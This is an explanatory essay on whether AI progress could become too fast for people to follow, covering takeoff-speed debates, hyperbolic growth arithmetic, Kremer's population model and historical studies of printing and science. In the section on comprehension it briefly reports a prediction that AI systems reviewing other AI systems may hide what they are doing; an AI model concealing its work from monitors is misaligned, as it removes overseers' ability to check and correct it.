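# Will AI progress become too fast to follow? The spread of information, the speed of takeoff, and the limits of forecasting

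## What would it mean for AI progress to be too fast to follow?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that used to need human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or holding a conversation. These systems have improved quickly during the 2020s, and some people expect them to improve so quickly that nobody will be able to keep up. One common form of that expectation starts from communication rather than from AI. It has four steps:

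1. Information circulates faster than it used to.
2. Invention therefore speeds up, because inventors learn sooner what others have found.
3. People's capacity to follow what is new grows more slowly, or hardly at all.
4. So change eventually outruns comprehension.

In this argument, AI pushes the process further because it can read and write faster than any person.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. The information inventors need may not spread faster, for instance because companies keep their methods secret. Invention may depend more on experiments, money and machines than on news, in which case faster news changes little. Readers may also become able to follow more, because they get new tools along with inventors. Even if the rest of the argument holds, people may still be able to follow progress without reading everything. Chemists, for example, generally know which results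 matter to their own work, though none of them reads all of chemistry.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI forecasting published by the American policy research organisation RAND, illustrates both the strain on readers and the use of new tools. While the team was writing, between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading companies released major new models, and each model briefly held top places on the standard tests before the next one overtook it. The annual International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI systems had advanced. Sarma and colleagues kept pace partly by having language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) write most of their draft. They then had to find and correct the invented citations and outdated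 facts in it.

### Fast, accelerating, sudden, or hard to understand

The phrase "too fast to follow" combines several things that need not occur together. Progress is fast if a lot of it happens in a year. It accelerates, in the sense that matters most here, if the percentage growth rate rises. A technology that doubles its performance every year for ten years is progressing very fast but, by this measure, not accelerating. Progress can also accelerate while remaining slow, as when growth rises from 1% to 2% a year.

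AI progress may accelerate because AI can help to build AI. The blog essay *davidson on takeoff speeds* contrasts two worlds. In one, past AI progress doesn't contribute to later progress, and the field advances at a constant rate. In the other, AI does perhaps 1% of the work of creating the next AI, later 5% or 50%, and eventually all of it. A year of quick progress could occur in either world.

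A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a technology's performance, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine has improved by 10% a year, and a new version is 2.6 times as good as the last. That is ten years' progress in one step, even if the old rate then resumes. Whether people see such a jump coming depends on what they measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once somebody knows which quantity to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. A smooth curve drawn afterwards is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have followed events as they happened.

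How well people can follow AI progress depends on more than its speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicted in autumn 2026 that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, which may be able to hide what they are doing. That could happen even if progress were moderate, as long as the work were opaque enough. A fast process can also be easy to follow in outline. For example, someone who knows nothing about chip design can still understand that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

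### The laboratory and the rest of the world

Keeping up with AI laboratories is different from keeping up with AI's effects on work, law and daily life. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: capability, when a system can do a task; deployment, when organisations start using it; and societal transformation, when its use changes how people live.

Surveyed researchers put these stages decades apart. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Framing the same question differently can move answers by ten to fifteen years, but a shift of that size would leave most of the 69-year gap.

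Others expect the delay to be much shorter. The essay *My AI Opinions* points to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which regulation has delayed by only about five years, and adds that AI will need no government approval for some jobs. Success in those jobs would then provide evidence to persuade regulators elsewhere.

Whichever view is right, evidence about how fast AI improves is poor evidence about how fast it changes workplaces. New models can arrive every few weeks while most offices run as they did before. If laboratories stopped improving their systems tomorrow, the spread of existing ones would keep changing workplaces for years.

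### Vinge's horizon and the three schools

The best-known claim that prediction will break down altogether comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that beyond that point "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He drew part of his evidence from other science fiction writers, who had once been able to set their most fantastic futures millions of years ahead, but now found their extrapolations running into "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

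Vinge called the event a singularity. *Is This the Singularity?* explains that in physics, a singularity is a point where gravity is so strong that the equations no longer make sense, and that nobody outside can observe what happens there because light cannot escape from close to it. The essay adds that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy. His argument doesn't need one, because existing models of the future assume that human minds do the inventing, and so become unreliable once other, better minds take over.

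Vinge also noticed that ideas were spreading faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, although he admitted that his own imagination might be failing with age. He considered the faster spread a symptom of the approaching singularity, whereas in the four-step claim it is the cause. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed". Progress would then be "too fast to follow" in the sense that people couldn't take in everything new, but it would not be beyond prediction.

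Other writers have used "singularity" for different ideas, which Yudkowsky sorted into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation he founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose advocates include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let people predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

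The core claim of Vinge's "event horizon" idea is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that we can't predict this future at all, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played chess at its level.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. It is a runaway increase in ability that happens when intelligence is used to improve intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

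Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 is making predictions about a period that should be unpredictable if there is an event horizon. They also assume that progress will keep to its old schedule after much faster minds have taken charge of it.

The four-step claim has this difficulty. Its premises resemble accelerating change and its conclusion resembles the event horizon, but people can forecast smooth acceleration comparatively well. The argument therefore needs another premise, either that human attention is limited or that a new kind of mind will appear. The Deep Blue example does not fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who cannot predict any of the computer's moves can still predict that it will beat most opponents.

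### How long a takeoff takes

Much of the debate about speed concerns the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days, from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. Vinge's novels mostly feature fast takeoffs. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes AI in them as becoming godlike almost instantly once it crosses a certain threshold.

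Bostrom's labels don't specify when to start and stop measuring. One solution is to define both points by what AI can do. *My AI Opinions* defines a "superhuman gap" that begins when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

In 2018, Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within a four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo presents this test alongside Bostrom's categories in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts.

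Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If the one-year doubling followed directly on the four-year one, world output would quadruple in five years. Such a takeoff would probably count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme, so two people can agree about the number of years and still disagree about whether to call it slow.

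Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to estimates of world output over the past twelve thousand years. He looked for periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records from so far back are sparse, and both cases could be artefacts of the estimates. No later period qualifies, not even the industrial revolution, so a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have almost no precedent.

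Economic output can also be a late sign of AI progress. The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Economic figures will then show an abrupt turn even if the technology has developed gradually for years.

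A reply to the post, evidently Christiano's own, works out where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. During the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With some growth in human output as well, the total more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

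If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling has come before it, so this takeoff is fast.

The reply also gives a reason to expect a slower takeoff than this arithmetic implies. Humans and AI systems often produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, so AI would start to raise output earlier. Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary with a slow takeoff. He thought it fairly likely that some plausible measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. His more recent warnings concern ability. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano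 saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about runaway progress often depend on the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that doubles every 4 months is 8 times its original size after a year, 1,024 times after 40 months, and more than a billion times after ten years. It never reaches infinity, because every further doubling takes another 4 months.

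In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking. Let the first doubling take 4 months again, but let each later one take 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the formula reaches infinity on that date.

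| Doublings completed | Size relative to the start | Months needed if every doubling takes 4 months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 80 | 35.1 |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 200 | 39.8 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 |

The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart early on. After five doublings, the hyperbolic curve is less than 4 months ahead, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide, but after fifty it is more than 13 years ahead.

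The date of the supposed infinity also depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the date moves from 40 months away to 80. At 1%, it moves to 400 months, or about 33 years. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, there would be no such date, and ten doublings would take about 64 months.

Growth would run into real limits before any quantity became infinite. In the example, the fiftieth doubling would take about 17 hours and the hundredth about five minutes, but chip factories take years to build, experiments take time to run, and electricity is finite. The formula must therefore stop holding by the 40-month mark. Christiano says that the current pace of AI development cannot continue indefinitely, although BetaKit also quotes him as seeing no evidence of a slowdown within the next four years. How hard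 the change would be to follow depends on how many doublings happen before growth reaches its limits. Just ten doublings, which would take 26 months, would multiply the quantity a thousandfold.

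## Does the spread of information speed up invention?

The idea that knowledge grows faster as it spreads is more than a century old, but its early supporters had little data to test it. Economists have since modeled how ideas and populations grow together, and studied times when the spread of knowledge suddenly improved or broke down.

### Early laws of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in a chapter of that name in his memoir, *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he had privately printed in 1906. He measured progress by the useful power that the world drew from coal, which had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines had improved. He used steamships as a rough check. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean behind engines of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234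 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes.

A constant doubling time of ten years is exponential growth, so the coal figures alone show no acceleration. Adams got the acceleration by assuming longer doubling times for earlier centuries, such as 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth. He admitted that the statistics did not go back before 1820, and wrote that the exact period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", although the acceleration was what he needed to prove.

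Adams attributed the acceleration to new natural forces, which he thought drew people in as the sun draws a comet, rather than to faster news. He came closest to the modern claim when he recalled four "impossibilities" that had become real before he was six: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. He could never learn which of them had done most to hasten the others. He also noted that the number of people doing research had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. Adams read this growth as a measure of how strongly the new forces attracted people, whereas later economists would treat it as a cause of progress.

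He was more definite about comprehension, estimating that scarcely one or two hundred people in the world could follow the mathematics of the newest science and that the average mind could no longer keep up by 1850. If science went on doubling its complexity every ten years, even mathematics would soon fail. But he did not predict this failure. The mind had reacted successfully to new forces for five or ten thousand years, and nothing proved that it would now stop, "but it would need to jump". He also allowed that growth might reach a limit, as a plant's does.

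Daniel Burnham, an American architect, linked acceleration more directly to the spread of knowledge. He told a town planning conference in London in 1910 that progress lay less in the number of facts than in knowledge "taking in a larger percentage of people as time goes on". He expected the next two generations to demand results that would astonish his own generation.

In his 1981 book *Critical Path*, the inventor Buckminster Fuller estimated that everything humanity knew in AD 1 took about 1,500 years to double. He estimated that the next doubling took 250 years, until about 1750, and the one after that took 150 years, until 1900.

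Fuller's doubling times shrink, as they do in hyperbolic growth, but knowledge has no agreed unit and the series is too short to extend. His last doubling took 0.6 times as long as the one before it. If that ratio had held for every doubling after 1900, knowledge would become infinite in 2125. The doubling before that took only a sixth as long as its predecessor, and using that ratio after 1900 instead would give a date of 1930.

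### Twenty generations of information revolution

The historian Ada Palmer argues in *We are an information revolution species* (2023) that people have been living through an information revolution for twenty generations. Paper, woodblocks, movable type, pamphlets, the telegraph, radio and television each changed how people shared information, and none arrived all at once. Johannes Gutenberg's bulky Bibles date from around 1450. Slim pocket books followed forty years later, and networks of news riders and pamphleteers twenty years after that. By Palmer's account, a printed version of Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses appeared in London only seventeen days after he published them in Wittenberg in 1517. People alive then could remember when scribes took six months to make one book.

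Some people noticed the spread of printed books as it happened. VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change* quotes Werner Rolewinck, who wrote in 1474 that printing had spread an "infinite number of works" that very few students could once have consulted, even in Paris or Athens.

Palmer expects the AI revolution to be faster than the earlier ones, but she thinks such upheaval is normal and manageable. When spreadsheets began to do in seconds what had taken accountants weeks, accountants learned to use them and did more. Scribes, quill-makers and typists fared worse, and Palmer wants safety nets and retraining for people whose work AI threatens. She thinks we have an advantage over Gutenberg's generations because we know how to build safety nets.

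This history supports the premise that information has come to travel faster. It is less relevant to invention, because most of the results Palmer lists are political, such as the Reformation and the civil rights movement, and the fact that a text could reach London in seventeen days shows little about how often people invent things. How reassuring the history is depends on how much time people have to adapt. Fifteenth-century readers had forty years between the great Bibles and the pocket books, long enough for a new generation to grow up with print. If AI leaves people much less time, the precedent is weaker. Safety nets would still protect their incomes, but would not help them understand what was going on.

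### Why circulation should help inventors

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Two bakers can use the same recipe but not the same sack of flour. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) builds on one consequence of this, that the cost of inventing a technology does not depend on how many people use it. A discovery that reaches a million people can therefore do far more good than one that reaches ten, for the same research cost.

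The spread of information also saves inventors from repeating each other's work. If two laboratories spend a year each on the same problem, unaware of each other, two years of work produce one result. If one of them instead solves the problem and publishes after six months, the other can spend the rest of the year on something else. The real saving is a little smaller, because a second team sometimes catches the first one's mistakes.

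Inventors often combine old ideas into new ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 different pairs, and forty can form 780. The economist Martin Weitzman developed this argument in 1998, but in his model people eventually have more promising combinations than they can work through. Growth is then limited by the effort of turning possible ideas into usable ones, so spreading more ideas would do little to speed up invention.

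The economic historian Joel Mokyr stresses the cost of finding out what other people already know. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that Mokyr counts the printing press among the most important inventions for lowering that cost. The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and many of the new books were practical. The earliest known printed mathematics text, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494, and by 1550 printers had produced hundreds of manuals for merchants.

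However, some knowledge did not spread through books, including how to print. Casting durable metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. The first known published instructions appeared in 1540, nearly a century after Gutenberg's invention. Until then the technique spread mainly when trained printers moved to another city. Dittmar thinks print probably played a limited part in spreading industrial techniques in general, because these depended heavily on skilled workers moving.

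### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Kremer combined two old ideas. One is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. The other, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that the available technology limits how many people the land can feed.

Let A stand for the level of technology and p for population. The amount of land is fixed, so output is

output = A × p^α,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by p gives income per person:

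income per person = A ÷ p^(1 − α).

Better technology makes everyone richer, and more people on the same land make everyone poorer. Malthus's idea enters at this point. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level, y, and shrinks when it is below, so population settles at the size that brings income back to y:

p = (A ÷ y)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)).

Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is about one-third. The exponent is then 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

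The model also needs a rule for invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then

growth rate of A = g × p.

Population grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α).

More people have more ideas, those ideas make it possible to feed more people, and the percentage growth rate of population rises in proportion to population itself. If a population follows this rule and starts out growing by 0.1% a year, it doubles after 500 years, again after another 250, and again after another 125. This growth is hyperbolic, and the formula gives an infinite population after 1,000 years.

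If the rule is right, the growth rate divided by the population should be about the same in every period. The last column of this table shows that ratio, calculated using Kremer's population estimates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth after that date (% a year) | Growth per billion people (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
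| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

From 1000 to 1960 the population in the table grows more than elevenfold, while the last column stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The fit is looser than these rows suggest. Population did not grow between 1200 and 1300, during the Mongol invasions, or between 1600 and 1650, when war devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China. And after farming began, population grew many times faster than the rule predicts, although the absolute numbers were tiny.

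Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of population estimates. He also pointed out that a quantity doesn't predict population growth well just because it rises over time. The calendar year, for example, predicts it very poorly.

The rule stopped working in the second half of the twentieth century. Population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, although there were more people than ever to have ideas. Kremer attributes the fall to rising incomes, since people in rich societies have fewer children. Better technology still made people richer, but it no longer led to a larger population. A formula that assumes it does can then fail badly. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues whose analysis Kremer followed, is named after the date on which its equation made world population infinite.

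The economist Charles Jones objected to the rule that every invention improves technology by the same percentage. Under that rule, growth should speed up as population rises, but productivity growth after the Second World War was steady or falling. Jones thought it more plausible that each invention adds a smaller percentage as technology advances, which is one form of falling research productivity. In that case, technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing.

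Kremer showed that his account of the past still holds, in a weaker form, if each invention adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Doubling the population then raises its growth rate by about 59% rather than 100%.

### Regions cut off after the ice age

A trend over time could have many causes, so Kremer also compared places. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small neighbouring Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another for thousands of years. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster.

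In 1500, just after Columbus's voyage had restored contact, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World came first. The Americas were second, with the cities, farming and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. They had also lost the ability to make bone tools, which archaeologists know their ancestors had.

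Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's 10,000 years alone as the longest isolation in known human history. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no influence on technology, there would be a one in 24 chance that the four surviving societies would rank in the same order by technology as by population. With Flinders Island included, the chance falls to one in 120.

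He then used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500. He chose the rate of invention so that the prediction for the Old World was correct.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

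The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is more than six times too low. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed growth of about 3.4% a year per billion people, around five times the rate in most later rows of the population table. He suggests that errors in the starting population and separation dates may explain part of the gap. The regions also differed in climate and in available plants and animals, and five cases are too few to rule out that these differences produced the ranking.

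The comparison tests the effect of connection as well as population size, since the Old World's advantage depended on its many peoples being able to learn from one another. Ancient Britain is a smaller example. It fell behind after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use what other countries have invented, not because Belgians have invented a lot.

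The people of the Old World gained from being connected even though fire and iron tools took centuries or millennia to spread across it. Kremer's evidence therefore doesn't show how much modern countries that already exchange ideas would gain from exchanging them faster.

### Printing and the growth of European cities

Dittmar studied the printing press, which made information much cheaper to circulate within two generations. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of about 1,800 historic European cities. Records of income by city don't exist for this period, so he used population as a sign of prosperity. Cities mostly grew by attracting migrants. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with those that did not, allowing for their size and country, whether they were ports or capitals, whether they had a university, and how well their institutions protected property.

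Dittmar found no statistically significant growth advantage between 1400 and 1500 for cities that adopted printing. Between 1500 and 1600, those cities grew by an extra 0.19 log points, which left them about 21% larger than otherwise similar cities.

Printers might have picked cities that were about to flourish. To check this, Dittmar compared cities by their distance from Mainz. The technique was secret and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle there, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press. Cities nearer Mainz grew faster after printing began, though distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with growth before then.

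Using only the differences in adoption that distance explains, he estimated an effect of 0.58 log points, or nearly 80%. He repeated the estimate with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none produced a significant effect. The 80% estimate is very imprecise, though, and by the usual statistical standard it is compatible with anything from about 1% to more than 200%.

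Ports with early presses grew much faster than ports without them, although Dittmar's sample included only 16 ports with an early press. Inland, cities with presses had only a small advantage, which could have been due to chance. This pattern fits his explanation that print taught merchants arithmetic, accounting and business methods, which were most useful where trade was easiest.

People in printing cities also had much better access to books, because transporting a book about 360 kilometres added 20% to its price. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities that printed more material for business education also tended to grow more.

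This is good evidence that easier access to information helped cities, but only indirect evidence about invention. A city can grow because its merchants keep better accounts, without anyone inventing anything. It can also grow at the expense of its neighbours, although Dittmar found no sign that presses held back cities without them. Other economists have looked for an effect of printing on the productivity of whole economies and found none. Mokyr, despite his emphasis on access to knowledge, thinks the total effect was small.

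The early printing cities' lead grew more slowly after 1600. Measured from 1500, it was about 21% by 1600 and about 35% by 1800. We should expect some slowing once other cities had presses too, but printing itself had also stopped improving quickly. After falling by two-thirds in the first fifty years, the price of books only halved over the next three hundred.

### Scientists cut off by war, and universities connected by Bitnet

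Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*, measured the effect on science more directly by studying a period when less information passed between countries. The First World War divided scientists into hostile camps, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the fighting ended. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less often. The titles of papers from different countries also became less alike, which suggests that researchers knew less about research abroad.

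War disrupts science in many ways, so a fall in output alone would be weak evidence that losing access to research was the cause. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to much more of the work it depended on.

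The scientists who had relied on foreign research then published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that was nominated for a Nobel Prize. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The patent measure is the most relevant here because it shows whether scientific ideas reached technology. These scientists may also have lost foreign equipment or collaborators, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those losses from the effect of losing knowledge.

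The quality of the missing research mattered a lot. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%. So circulating much more information may do little for invention if most of it is ordinary work, and it could even do harm if it made the best papers harder to find.

The economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb (2008) studied the effect of Bitnet, an early computer network that linked American universities in the 1980s. They combined the dates on which universities joined with publication data from seven engineering journals, and found that researchers at connected universities collaborated more. Middle-ranking universities gained most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones. But collaboration is an input to research, so this is better evidence about who took part than about how fast engineering advanced.

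### How much speed is left to gain

Together, the war and printing studies are strong evidence that people produce more when they have access to what others know. But each study measures the effect of a single change in access. Invention could accelerate without limit only if access kept improving and each improvement helped as much as the last.

A simple calculation shows why that is unlikely. Suppose each invention takes a year of experiments, which cannot start until news of the previous invention arrives. If the news takes six months, as long as Palmer's scribes took to copy a book, there is a new invention every eighteen months. If it takes seventeen days, as Luther's theses did, there is one about every twelve and a half months, so the rate of invention rises by more than 40%. Making the news instantaneous adds only about another 5%. After that, only quicker experiments would speed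 up invention.

Real research is less orderly than this. Besides shortening delays, the internet lets people search old work, share data and find collaborators they would not otherwise have met. These benefits may still grow, but the limit Weitzman described applies to them too, because somebody has to choose among the ideas and try them out.

In Kremer's model, the long acceleration came from growth in the number of people who could have ideas and share them. The equations did not include the speed of news. The acceleration lasted for thousands of years, through plagues and wars, then faded within a few decades once richer families began to have fewer children.

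## Has technological change kept accelerating?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known argument that change keeps speeding up. Kurzweil argues that biological and technological evolution both use the best methods from one stage to create the next, so later stages take less time. People also put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. When one approach reaches its limits, inventors switch to another, as they did from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

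Kurzweil supports this with a history of shrinking gaps between major changes. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. Our species developed within hundreds of thousands of years, and the first technologies, such as sharp edges and fire, took tens of thousands. A fundamental change in technology took only a century or two by AD 1000 and, Kurzweil thought, a few years by 2001.

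Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. He therefore expected a century's worth of progress, at the 2001 rate, within 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth during the twenty-first century. These figures work if the whole of each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. Ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years' worth. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, a century's worth takes about 30 years, and the total by 2101 is nearer 15,000 years' worth. On either calculation, progress would eventually, in his words, "rupture our ability to follow it", at least for people who did not merge with their machines.

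Like Fuller's units of knowledge, a "year of progress" has no agreed size. Computers are easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so the improvement accelerated. For the number of transistors on a chip, however, the estimated doubling time grew longer. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, estimated it at one year in 1965 but had raised this to two years by 1975.

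### Who chooses the milestones?

A central graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, uses historical milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis collected from fifteen timelines. Modis became a critic, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he admits that the data had serious weaknesses. He had supplied the dates for one timeline himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor posted online. Only one dated timeline ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

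Modis grouped the 302 events into 28 major milestones and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, which gives

change = importance ÷ time to the next milestone.

A milestone that comes 50 years before the next one therefore counts as ten times as much change as one that comes 500 years before the next. If the recent milestones on the list are closer together in time, the formula must show acceleration, so it is not an independent measurement of change.

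Recent milestones might be closer together only because people remember recent events better. Modis raises this possibility after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. If events seem less important as they recede into the past, people in any century will see milestones cluster near their own time. Modis's list has a single entry, dated about 2,400 years ago, for democracy, city states, the Greeks and Buddha, while the entry shared by the internet and the human genome comes only 45 years after the transistor's.

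An exponential curve fitted to the milestones predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022 and infinite change within another year. That did not happen, even if we count every major AI model as a milestone. But memory cannot explain all of the long-run acceleration, because population estimates also show it and do not depend on anyone's choice of great inventions.

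### Exponential curves that bend

Modis's main objection is that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. In the simplest version, growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still possible. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and stop multiplying when they run out. With M as the ceiling, t₀ as the midpoint and a as the steepness, the size at time t is

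size = M ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Early on, this curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15% only once growth has covered about 13% of the distance to the ceiling, when the quantity can still grow more than sevenfold. US oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 before diverging from it.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but expects a new one to start whenever an old one flattens. Modis replies that the chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He may be right, but this doesn't help much unless we can tell where the larger ceiling is, and his own attempts show how hard that is. A curve he fitted to world population since 1900 flattens during this century, while another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, rises to 1.75 trillion people by 2700.

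He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. S-curves are a good reason to doubt that any trend will continue forever, but forecasters can rarely use them to predict when a trend will stop.

### The doomsday equation

The clearest example of an accelerating trend that stopped comes from a 1960 paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois. They argued that crowding slows population growth among animals that cannot communicate well, because those animals compete for food. People can share information and form coalitions, so they suggested that a larger human population might cope with nature better and grow faster.

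They let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. If T is the number of years left until a final date, then

population = 179 billion ÷ T^0.99.

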